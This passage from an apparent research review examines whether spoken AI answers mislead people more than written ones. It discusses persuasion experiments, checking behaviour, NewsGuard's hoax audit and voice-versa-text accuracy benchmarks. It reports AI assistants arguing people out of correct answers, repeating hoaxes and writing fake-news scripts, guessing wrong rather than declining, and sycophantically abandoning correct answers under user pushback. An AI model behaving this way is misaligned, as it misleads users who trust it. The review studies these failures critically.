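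The comparison also changed the source of the recommendation, not only whether people read or heard it. Readers saw an online customer review, while listeners heard a voice assistant. The suitcase recommendation began "Last week, I bought a C.K.L suitcase", which is an odd claim for a voice assistant to make. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have shown some people the assistant's recommendation on a screen and played others a recording of the customer.

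In *Text vs. Voice*, a Marketing Science Institute report, Iglesias and Packard (2023) suggest that AI agents may influence people more through text than through voice. But they measured how willing people were to share personal information, not whether people believed or followed what the AI told them.

In their first experiment, 251 people imagined setting up an account with an online grocer. Those who read the AI assistant's greeting rated their willingness to share information at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.78 for those who heard it. In the second, 205 students imagined answering a doctor's assistant before an appointment:

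| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| Human assistant | 4.86 | 5.81 |

Iglesias and Packard argue that people see text as a machine's natural way of communicating and speech as a human's. The quality of the voices may also have affected the results, since the human voice came from an actor and the AI voice from Google Translate. People who don't want to tell a talking machine their medical history may still believe what it says about appendicitis, so these results don't contradict the suitcase experiments. Neither set of experiments tested false factual claims.

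### How far typed assistants already move people

Typed AI assistants are already very persuasive, and any effect voice adds comes on top of that. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, exchanging typed messages for up to five minutes per question. The advisor argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, true or false.

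In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the AI always disagreed with them. When the AI had been right in the first four conversations and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded participants in 23 of 24 cases (96%). When it had been right in only half of them, it persuaded participants in 15 of 21 cases (71%). Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 79% to 100% and 48% to 89%. People who are unsure also change their answers easily, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

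The third experiment was a harder test because the last question was one that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI still talked 42% of them out of the right answer. A message that only named the wrong answer persuaded 17%, so most of the effect came from the conversation. That fits *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which typed conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

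The AI's record made a difference only when participants learned the right answers along the way. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer after a conversation:

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people noticeably warier of the fifth. Most voice assistant users get such feedback only if they look the answer up or something goes wrong. If speech makes people check less, they could keep trusting an unreliable assistant even if each spoken answer is no more persuasive than a written one.

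The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors, again in writing. In the last conversation, the AI succeeded 63% of the time when arguing for a false answer, and humans 33%. Jones and colleagues measured only immediate changes of answer, not whether people still held the false belief later.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to hear or read the same model's arguments for false claims and then measured whether they changed their minds. Frantzi and colleagues write that evidence comparing the persuasiveness of voice and text agents "remains sparse".

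*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) had part of the necessary design, a randomised trial that included two versions of ChatGPT's voice mode, but it measured psychosocial effects, not belief in false claims. The researchers also instructed the engaging version to reflect users' emotions and the neutral one to concentrate on accurate information, so the two could differ in their words as well as their sound.

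The third experiment by Jones and colleagues would be a good starting point for the missing trial. One group could read the AI's replies while another heard the same replies, and the researchers could ask the questions again a month later. If speech raised the AI's success from 42% to 52%, the trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to use questions that people felt sure about. On questions they felt unsure about, a typed assistant with a good record already succeeded 96% of the time, so a voice could hardly do better.

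## Google's experiment and the evidence on checking

People who believe a false answer can still find the mistake by looking it up, so a believable voice does less harm to those who check. Most of the experiments on belief didn't record whether anyone checked. *Believing Anthropomorphism*, by Cohn and colleagues, describes a large experiment at Google in which participants at least said whether they would.

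The 2,165 participants were American adults aged 18 to 90. Each put 20 questions to what looked like a chatbot, although the researchers had fixed both the questions and the answers in advance. Each of five topics (medication, health, careers, travel and cooking) had four questions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are and how much a dash of salt is. Half the participants only read the answers on a screen, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice speak them.

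After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong. They also answered "Would you validate the system's answer with other sources?" with no, maybe or yes. At the end they rated how trustworthy the system was overall.

Adding the voice raised the accuracy ratings (p < .001) but had no significant overall effect on perceived risk (p = .26), willingness to check (p = .46) or how trustworthy people found the system. As with Alexa and Wikipedia, people's general opinion of the system was a poor predictor of how they rated its answers.

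### How much the voice changed

The paper gives these effects as coefficients from an ordinal regression, a statistical model for ratings that come in ordered steps. They can be converted into rough percentages for a participant with average tendencies:

| | Text | Text and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Rates an answer "completely accurate" | 33% | 38% |
| Would check an answer ("yes") | 59% | 57% |

For willingness to check, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points lower with the voice to about 2 points higher. So the voice could have discouraged a few people from checking, but it is unlikely to have had a large effect on what they said they would do. The question could detect differences, since by the same conversion about 74% would check an answer about medication and only 46% one about travel.

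The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The effect is 0.1 on the model's scale, with a reported standard error of 0.0042, which would put it 23 standard errors from zero. But some people rate everything more generously than others, and asking each person 20 questions doesn't remove that difference. Given the model's estimate of how much participants varied, the standard error should be about √(2.6 ÷ 2,165) = 0.035. The same calculation gives almost exactly the standard errors that the paper reports for risk and checking, so the one for accuracy is probably a software or copying error. With a standard error of 0.035, the effect is a little under three standard errors from zero and p is about .005, which is still decent evidence that the voice made answers seem more accurate.

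The text stayed on the screen in both groups, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a voice to text. Participants who heard the answers could also reread them, and could search on the device they were already using. These conditions are fairly close to ChatGPT Voice with its live transcript, but they provide little evidence about how people use a smart speaker without a screen.

The experiment also doesn't test overreliance. The paper describes no planted errors, and its analysis doesn't separate true answers from false ones. If the answers were mostly correct, the people who heard the voice may have been right to rate them as more accurate. We would need false answers to find out whether a voice stops people from checking what they should.

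### A podcast study that could mean either thing

People might check more if they knew a voice was artificial. In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played 60 people a podcast of about five and a half minutes, made with Google's NotebookLM. In it, two synthetic hosts discuss AI-generated videos in universities. One group knew that AI had made the podcast. The other was told nothing about its origin and presumably took the hosts for people.

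Hebbel-Seeger concludes that listeners who knew about the AI felt less need to fact-check the podcast. The informed group rated that need at 2.00 out of 5, and the other group rated it at 2.57 (p = .038). Nearly all the participants were familiar with generative AI, and Hebbel-Seeger suggests that good experiences with it had led them to see it as competent.

The note under the results defines 1 as "fully agree" and 5 as "fully disagree". On that scale a lower score means a stronger wish to check, so the result is the opposite of the article's conclusion. The other three measures would reverse too, meaning the informed listeners trusted the hosts and the content less, though none of those differences was significant. This reading would fit better with a review of 13 studies that Hebbel-Seeger cites, in which people trusted work less after learning that AI was involved.

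The mistake could be in the note or in the interpretation, and the article doesn't include enough information to tell which. Even if the scale were clear, one result with p = .038 among four tests would not pass the standard correction for multiple tests. The study isn't safe to cite for either conclusion.

### Seven per cent admitted looking something up

At the end of their experiments with Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia, Anderl and colleagues asked participants whether they had checked any of the facts online during the study. In the first experiment, 44 of 600 said they had, as did 50 of 716 in the second. The share did not differ significantly between the voice assistant, the chatbot and the encyclopedia in either experiment (p = .47 and p = .71).

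Seven per cent is far below the nearly six in ten who told Google they would check. Some of the gap must arise because people don't always do what they say they will, but participants also had little reason to check. They got £2.25 however they rated the answers, they hadn't chosen the topics, and they had no decision to make about appendicitis or Slovenia. Looking things up would only have made the study take longer. The article mentions no instruction against checking, but some people may have checked and not admitted it because they thought it was cheating.

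The researchers then excluded everyone who had checked, as they had said in advance they would. This makes sense in a study of whether people can spot errors unaided, but it means the findings on discernment describe only people who didn't check or didn't admit to it.

These figures are also too small to show much about the effect of voice. In the first experiment, each format had about 200 participants before exclusions. If 7% of readers check and voice halves that rate, an experiment this size has only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, voice would have to cut the rate to about 1.5%. Participants also answered a single yes-or-no question about the whole study, so nobody knows whether those who checked had looked up a true answer or a false one.

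There is some reason to expect an effect, because a 2017 paper by Jun, Meng and Johar, cited by Anderl and colleagues, found that people check facts less when they sense the presence of others. The paper studied the presence of people, so the finding may not apply to machines. If it does, typing to a chatbot should discourage checking about as much as talking to Alexa, because participants felt at least as much social presence with ChatGPT.

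### Some people always check and others never do

The best measurements of checking come from typed chatbots. Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment with warm and neutral chatbots in which participants installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. Each of the six questions came with the chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search, and participants could use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

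Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The other 54, about a quarter, checked some answers but not others. In the researchers' model, about 90% of the variation that other factors didn't explain came from differences between people, and almost none came from differences between questions.

The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether participants visited another website (p = .92). Participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they evidently weren't good at judging that. The wrong answers were plausible and resembled the right ones, so these results may not apply to an answer that contradicts itself, like the one about the wolf.

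Warmth had no detectable effect on checking either (p = .50), although it made people agree more with wrong answers. In the Google experiment, voice similarly made answers seem more accurate without changing whether people said they would check. A pleasant manner may therefore lead people to accept more errors even if they check just as often.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so visiting other websites could have lowered people's trust. Someone who looks up an answer and catches the chatbot in a mistake will probably report less trust.

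Checking didn't always help. Consulting another AI system was linked with getting more answers right, but visiting ordinary websites had no detectable link. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and they took the wrong answer options from misleading search results. Searching would surely help more with a settled question, such as the number of bones in the human body. Still, the number of pages people open doesn't show how many mistakes they correct.

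The true share of people who never check may be higher than in this sample. The researchers removed 32 of the original 231 participants, some partly because they had given nearly identical ratings throughout and used no source. The rest knew an extension was recording the pages they visited, which may have encouraged them to look diligent.

If habits are this strong, speech can reduce checking only among some people. Those who never check can't check less, and those who check everything will look up a false spoken answer whether or not it sounded suspicious, provided they can get to a screen. The people most at risk are those who check only when something seems wrong. If speech makes errors harder to notice, as the German experiments suggest, they will check less often.

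### Offering people a button

In 2026, Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested whether a chatbot can get people to check its answers by offering to do the checking for them. The experiment follows the logic of cues and heuristics in Sundar's MAIN model. The 477 participants thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

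The participants also got one of four versions of the chatbot:

- no means of verification
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that they had to click before they could go on
- a verification button that they could ignore

According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants verified the answer when they had the choice. The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claim.

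People who click an optional button may have been sceptical already, so their lower trust doesn't prove that the button caused it. The compulsory button is a better test because trusting people had to click it too, but McVerry doesn't give separate results for the two buttons. People would be expected to trust an answer about ginger less after a check of the evidence, so the more useful finding is how many were willing to click, especially compared with the seven per cent in the earlier experiments.

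| | What checking involved | Share who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Saying that they would | 57–59% for a typical participant |
| Anderl and colleagues | Searching the web, with no reward | 7% |
| Liao and Sundar | Clicking an optional button | nearly half |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening a website, with a bonus for accuracy | 68% at least once |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and participants differed and the last study gave people six chances to check. But checking clearly varies a lot between settings, plausibly because of how easy and rewarding it is. Those factors could easily matter more than whether an answer is spoken.

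A speaker without a screen has no button to click. It could offer aloud to check its answer, but people would have to listen to the offer every time, and a second answer from the same system is not an independent check. According to the IWM news item on the thesis, Gaiser also sees promise in interactive verification, but only if users engage with it instead of "simply accepting the initial spoken answer".

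### Watching people use Alexa

In experiments, people get questions they didn't ask. For their 2025 paper *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people aged 19 to 80 look up health questions in the north-eastern United States. The participants all investigated whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, then a question of their own, such as whether a jellyfish sting needed hospital treatment. They used Google, ChatGPT and Alexa, and thought aloud as they searched.

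Seventeen of the 27 said they wouldn't normally ask Alexa such questions. Eight thought short spoken answers were convenient for simple tasks or when little was at stake. Most of the native English speakers ignored Alexa's voice and read its answer on the screen, a fairly clear sign that they preferred reading to listening when they had the choice.

These participants were keen to check answers, at least while a researcher was observing them. They tended to treat AI answers as a starting point, and the more serious the health problem, the more likely they were to say they would consult another source. About half mentioned trusting information because it matched something they had already seen or heard. That is reasonable if the sources are independent, but two assistants can repeat the same mistake.

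Alexa usually named a source, unlike the version of ChatGPT that most participants used. But 11 people thought Alexa's sources were poor, and five complained about broken or misleading links for further information. One participant found Alexa's answer convincing and asked for more, but was taken to a general Amazon page. "I actually don't know how to get back to it now", the participant said. This person wanted to check the answer, but the product made that difficult. In a survey that measured only how often people check, this would look like a lack of interest.

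The study can't show whether Alexa discourages checking. Everyone used Google first, then ChatGPT, then Alexa, so they had already researched the same question twice when they heard Alexa's answer. The participants were acquaintances or contacts of the researchers, and three quarters had a degree. Wardle and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries have since begun to link to sources.

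Gaiser seems to have found the opposite in her doctoral thesis, which she defended in March 2026, that smart speaker users rarely question what they hear. The IWM item gives no figures and doesn't explain how she established this, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

Both could be true. Wardle and colleagues gave people medical questions and time to investigate them, while people at home often ask a speaker about the weather or a recipe. They may rarely question those answers because they rarely need to. The worry is that they will question answers about medicines just as rarely.

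### When checking costs more

A person might decide whether to check by comparing the effort with the likely benefit. On this view, checking is worth it when

chance that the answer is wrong × harm that checking would prevent > cost of checking

If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a shop's opening time is wrong, and a wasted trip would take 30 minutes, checking saves three minutes on average. That makes it worth doing at a desk, where it takes one minute, but not for a driver who would have to spend five minutes pulling off the road.

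A persuasive voice can reduce the expected saving from checking by making an error seem less likely. If the suspected chance of an error falls from 10% to 8%, the expected saving falls to 2.4 minutes, and the person at the desk should still check. Driving increases the effort of checking, which changes the decision in this example. In Google's experiment, checking took the same effort in both groups, so the experiment could only have detected the effect of persuasion.

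The numbers are invented, and the results from Yazan and colleagues suggest that many people don't weigh each answer in this way. But even people who habitually check answers need a free hand and another source to consult. A few participants whom Wardle and colleagues observed said voice was useful when they couldn't type, for example while driving. A driver can ask the assistant a follow-up question, but has to wait until the end of the journey to consult anything else, and by then may have acted on the answer or forgotten the doubt. Someone who hears an answer through smart glasses on a walk has to stop and take out a phone, which is less inconvenient but probably enough to deter a check that seemed only slightly worthwhile.

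These findings may not apply to blind users. Google's experiment admitted only people with normal or corrected vision. *Understanding voice‐based information uncertainty* (2023) points out that people judge on-screen information partly by visual cues such as its appearance, which voice interfaces lack. Blind people already judge information without those cues. Many use screen readers, which speak the text of a web page and let them go back over a line, so they may be better than sighted people at catching a mistake by ear. Finding a second source may still take them longer, particularly on a badly designed website.

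Checking is also harder for people whom the device often misunderstands. The easiest way to check an answer on a smart speaker is to ask again, which doesn't help someone who can't get the first question understood. In the study by Wardle and colleagues, just over half of the participants reported misheard questions or other trouble with voice control. One Mandarin speaker had to ask the researcher to repeat a question to Alexa.

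### What a field test would measure

There is moderately good evidence that adding a voice to text doesn't greatly change how willing people say they are to check an answer. It is still unclear whether people actually check less after hearing an answer than after reading it, especially when they are away from a screen.

A proper test would follow people for several weeks as they used an assistant in their daily lives. The system would randomly answer each person's own questions in speech alone, text alone or both, so that everyone got all three formats. Because checking depends so much on habit, comparing each person's checking across formats would remove most of the variation that makes comparisons between different people imprecise.

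With participants' permission, the researchers would record which pages participants opened after an answer, as Yazan and colleagues did, and what participants were doing when they asked the question. A follow-up question to the same assistant should count separately from a visit to an independent source. The researchers could also send a short message in the evening to ask about checks that leave no record, such as talking to a pharmacist.

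The most important result would be how often people check false answers compared with true ones. Someone who checks three answers in ten at random will catch about three in ten errors, while someone who checks the three most doubtful answers could catch nearly all of them. A voice could therefore do harm without changing the overall rate of checking if it made people choose what to check more randomly. The researchers would also have to measure what people believed at the end, because a check that leads to a bad website doesn't correct anything.

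Such a test would have to be large. If people looked up 10% of false answers after reading them and 7% after hearing them, the researchers would need about 1,350 false answers in each of these two formats for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the answers are independent. If one answer in twenty were false, they would need 27,000 answers in each format. If 200 people each asked ten questions a day, divided equally among the three formats, the test would take about six weeks. A more accurate assistant would need a longer test unless the researchers planted errors, in which case they would have to choose harmless ones and correct them afterwards.

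## NewsGuard's audit: how often voice assistants say false things

The risk of leaving spoken answers unchecked also depends on how often assistants say false things. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and keeps a database of false claims spreading online, tested three voice assistants in early 2026. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, report that ChatGPT Voice repeated false claims in 22% of the tests, Gemini Live in 23% and Alexa+ in none.

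### Three ways of asking about a hoax

The researchers took 20 false claims from the database, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. One was that the children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in the New Year's Day fire in the Swiss ski town of Crans-Montana. No Ukrainians were known to be among the victims.

They put each claim to each assistant in three ways, which makes 60 prompts per assistant. A neutral question asked whether the claim was true. A leading question took the claim for granted and asked why or how it had happened. The third prompt asked for a script that presented the claim as fact, such as a radio news item. The false-claim rate is the share of prompts to which the assistant responded by repeating the falsehood as true:

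| | Neutral question | Leading question | Request for a script | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Gemini Live | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Alexa+ | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |

Blachez and colleagues report the script figures inconsistently. Their opening paragraph gives 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, but a later paragraph reverses them. Their chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, shows ChatGPT at 50%. That must be correct, because it produces the totals of 13 and 14, whereas the other order would give 12 and 15.

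### Most failures came from requests for a falsehood

Requests for a script account for 19 of the 27 failures. The person making such a request wants the falsehood, so the assistant isn't misleading them. But the clip could mislead people who later hear it without knowing how it was made. OpenAI has since added a watermark to supported audio from its newer voice model, so its verification tool can identify a clip as AI-generated. The watermark doesn't help someone who only plays the clip, and it doesn't show whether the content is true.

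Someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true is more likely to ask a neutral question, so the 5% figure is the relevant one for them. The overall rates of 22% and 23% give equal weight to all three kinds of prompt, but people surely do not use them equally often. If 90 of every 100 prompts about a hoax were neutral, nine were leading and one asked for a script, ChatGPT's rate would be about 6% and Gemini's about 7%.

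But the 5% is one failure in 20 questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The result is consistent with an assistant that almost never repeats a hoax and with one that does so a fifth of the time. The sample is also too small to show that Alexa+ is better than the others at answering neutral questions, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% would get through 20 of them without a failure 36% of the time. The difference on script requests is far too large to be due to chance.

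ChatGPT and Gemini together failed only one of 30 prompts about health claims, compared with 26 of 90 on other topics. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a radio segment saying the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe, it debunked the claim instead. This is encouraging, but AI companies probably prepare especially carefully for well-known vaccine myths, so the result may not apply to obscure errors, such as a wrong dose.

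### What sixty prompts leave out

The audit had no text condition, so it can't show whether these assistants say more false things aloud than in writing. NewsGuard also audits typed chatbots, but the results are not directly comparable. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but that audit used ten claims, not the 20 in the voice audit. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of cases and Gemini in about 17%. ChatGPT's rate was lower in the voice audit, but that audit took place months later.

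NewsGuard's audits have also differed in how they score refusals. In the voice audit, a reply such as "I can't help you with that" did not count as a failure, so an assistant that refused to discuss the news would have a failure rate of 0%. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, included such replies in the failure rate for an earlier NewsGuard audit of chatbots in seven languages. In the voice audit, Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, but Blachez and colleagues don't give a figure.

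All 20 claims were false, so the audit also couldn't measure whether an assistant wrongly rejects true ones. Similarly, an experiment that gives listeners only false answers can measure whether they believe those answers, but not how well they tell true answers from false ones.

Known hoaxes are an unusual kind of falsehood because somebody has already published a correction, which an assistant with web search can find. The audit is weak evidence about the falsehoods a language model makes up itself, such as a wrong opening time, and these may be more common in everyday use.

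NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test by two of the same NewsGuard researchers, using 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. NPR reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well. Because this test differed from the voice audit, it doesn't show whether the voice assistants have improved or typed chatbots were better all along. Typing the voice audit's 60 prompts into the same three assistants on the same day would have taken little effort. Adding 20 true claims would have shown whether Alexa+ could tell true claims from false ones or was just cautious.

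The ChatGPT result is also out of date, because OpenAI replaced the voice mode's model in July. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out in April that the voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, which reported a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. That model could get information about a fire in January 2026 only by searching the web.

### Why did Alexa+ refuse everything?

Amazon attributes Alexa+'s result to its use of reliable news. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, told NewsGuard that the company partners with the Associated Press, Reuters, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Forbes and more than 200 local newspapers. Blachez and colleagues accept this explanation in their subtitle, where they present it as the audit's finding that access to accurate news sources can prevent false claims.

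The audit didn't test that explanation. Rouhi also mentioned guardrails throughout the product, and nobody compared Alexa+ with and without its news sources. The results point more towards the guardrails. ChatGPT repeated only one claim when asked a neutral question but wrote scripts for ten, so it narrated at least nine claims that it had not repeated when asked neutrally. For Gemini, the figure is at least eight. Better information might not have stopped them, because they lacked a rule against writing fake news on request. Licensed news should matter most for neutral questions, where the three assistants hardly differed.

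Researchers could test Amazon's explanation by asking Alexa+ about false claims that none of Amazon's partners had covered. If Alexa+ relies on their reporting, it should do worse on those claims.

Voice assistants can also misreport reliable sources. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports that the older Alexa gave false answers and credited them to organisations that had debunked the claims. Alexa had apparently taken the claims from the fact checks and left out the verdicts. Listeners who heard a fact checker named as the source would have had good reason to believe the answer.

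### Alexa and the news in 2019

The older Alexa mostly failed in another way. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos audited it over two weeks in late 2019. They used a synthetic voice to ask an Echo Plus speaker 1,112 questions about topics trending on Google, and asked about each topic in four ways, including "What happened to…?" and "What is new with…?"

Of the relevant answers, 99.4% were accurate. That sounds excellent, but many questions never got a relevant answer:

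| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Asked | 1,112 |
| Alexa responded | 1,024 |
| Alexa understood the topic | 777 |
| The answer was relevant | 556 |
| The relevant answer was accurate | 553 |

So about half the questions got an accurate and relevant answer. A man had recently died in a fight over a chicken sandwich at Popeyes, a fast-food chain. When the researchers asked Alexa what had happened at Popeyes, it talked about Popeye, the cartoon sailor. They counted this answer as irrelevant, not false. Most people would notice such a mistake at once, so it is much less dangerous than a fluent answer about the restaurant with an invented detail.

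Alexa gave no identifiable source for 60.4% of its answers to questions it had understood. In another 14.6%, it said it had found nothing, so about 71% of the answers with some content had no identifiable source. Wikipedia supplied 18.6% and news organisations only 1.4%, all from Reuters and the Washington Post. The missing sources matter because listeners in the German experiments did not rate an answer lower for lacking one. These figures describe one product in 2019, and the share from news organisations is probably much higher now because of Amazon's news partnerships. NewsGuard didn't measure whether Alexa+ names those organisations aloud.

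### The same questions in text and in speech

NewsGuard's audit leaves open whether speaking makes an assistant less accurate. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, tested this more directly. They adapted 2,931 questions from five written tests so that a synthetic voice could read them out, then compared 12 voice systems with text models. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

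| | Short factual questions | Graduate science | Competition maths | Average of all five tests | Seconds before the reply began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 27.4 | 13.0 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o (text) | 37.5 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 48.3 | 42.2 | 74.8 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 with a separate narrator (voice) | 31.0 | 31.7 | 59.1 | 27.0 | 10.5 |

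Lin and colleagues emphasise the gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5, which is almost 69 percentage points in maths. But GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-realtime doesn't, so the comparison changes the model as well as the form of the answer. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it also answers without reasoning at length. It beat GPT-realtime by only about 4 points in maths and 5 on average. Most of the gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 therefore seems to come from using a weaker model for voice. Lin and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of speech, because the commercial systems differ in many ways.

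GPT-realtime still scored 10 points lower than GPT-4o on short factual questions, the kind people are most likely to ask a smart speaker. Web search, which only GPT-4o had, may explain some of the gap.

The 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% of what a voice assistant says is false, because the factual questions are difficult by design and questions the model didn't attempt also counted as not correct. Still, GPT-realtime and Google's equivalent were less likely than other systems to leave a question without a final answer. They tended to keep talking and give a wrong answer instead, which is worse for a listener than no answer.

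### Speed, reasoning and shorter answers

Lin and colleagues compare written reasoning to drafting and speech to a live performance. A text model can discard a faulty attempt and start again before the user sees anything. A voice system has to begin within a second or two to keep a conversation going, and it can't revise what the user has already heard.

They doubt that more thinking time would solve the problem, because one open model, Audio Flamingo 3, took six times as long in its thinking mode and did slightly worse. That model got under 2% right in both modes, so it was a poor test. Newer systems do benefit from more time. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 answers 71.8% of the questions in a spoken reasoning test correctly with minimal reasoning and 96.6% with high reasoning. The high setting removes nearly nine tenths of the errors but raises the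 delay from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. GPT-4o scored 92% on a written version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, so spoken input no longer rules out a high score.

Developers still have a reason to choose the faster setting. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, reasoning is set to low by default to keep delays short.

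GPT-Live partly avoids this trade-off because it can keep talking while a text model works on the harder questions. In OpenAI's results, given in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the new version of ChatGPT Voice at the high reasoning setting got 84.2% of graduate science questions right, compared with 45.3% for the old version. Its score on a test of finding obscure facts online was 75.2%, up from 0.7%. Since the new version still speaks its answers, gains this large are good evidence that speech itself was not the main problem.

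Not everyone gets the high setting. At launch, free users had a smaller voice model that could call only on the fast version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, not with the same text model answering in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers safety topics such as self-harm but reports no test of factual accuracy. The voice model passes on a question only if it classifies it as hard, and it may classify a question about a medicine as easy even when its own answer would be wrong.

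Accuracy can also drop when the answer is turned back into speech. In the last row of the table from Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 worked out the answer and a second model shortened it and made it speakable. This system got 59.1% of the maths questions right, while GPT-5 in writing got 74.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the second model, and found that the system was unusually prone to unsupported facts and contradictions. GPT-Live may do this better, but it has the same kind of handover. The example code in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes this instruction for the background model: "Reply in two short spoken sentences." An answer that short is easier to follow, but it leaves little room for an exception or a warning.

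In the spring, voice systems also did much worse than text systems on practical tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 278 tasks that required getting something done while following a company's rules. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text, while the voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 with a newer text model now ranks first on a later test in the same series, but that ranking compares only voice agents, so it doesn't show how far they are behind text.

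### Misheard questions

Background noise and unfamiliar accents can make a system mishear a question and answer a different one, but mishearing isn't the whole explanation for wrong answers. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares how four models answer the same questions in speech and in text, and all four did worse with speech. On one set of reasoning questions, the model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 12.8 percentage points lower with speech. Transcribing the recording first and giving the transcript to a language model recovered 7.5 of those points, so the words were evidently in the recording and the speech model made worse use of them. On another test, transcribing first made the results worse, and a single type of logic puzzle caused most of the overall gap between speech and text.

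In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), an experimental model did only 0.7% worse on average with speech than with text, although the gap was larger on questions that needed more reasoning.

These two studies concern spoken questions, not spoken answers. If someone types a question and ordinary text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud, the spoken reply has the same words as the written one, so it is equally accurate.

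Most of these tests use synthetic voices for the questions, so their results may be misleading. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) looks at questions that can't be answered from the recording. With synthetic speech, a system that first transcribed the recording made up an answer only 2.5% of the time, but with natural speech, even that system failed.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

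A model can also give the right answer and then abandon it because the user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) built SYAUDIO, a set of 4,319 audio questions, to test for it. After a model answered, the user might reject the answer, ask "Are you sure?" or suggest a different one. In another version, the question itself contained the wrong answer.

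For three models, the researchers varied whether the question and the user's misleading remark were typed or spoken. These are the shares of correct answers that the models changed, averaged over arithmetic and moral questions:

| | Remark typed | Remark spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Question typed | 14% | 18% |
| Question spoken | 19% | 42% |

The rate changed little when only the question or only the remark was spoken, but nearly tripled when both were. If the two effects added up, the rate with both spoken would be about 23%. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model retains a spoken question less well and gives more weight to a spoken remark.

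The average combines very different results. Qwen2-Audio, a small open model, went from 35% to 80%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 21% and the GPT-4o-mini models from 4% to 24%. The spoken remarks also seem to have been tested on far fewer questions. For GPT-4o-mini in arithmetic, all six percentages are consistent with a sample of 97 correct answers, compared with 1,235 when the remark was typed. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but all three models showed one.

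Although the models abandoned correct answers more often in speech than in text, they weren't more open to correction in general. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one 23% of the time in speech, compared with 31% in text.

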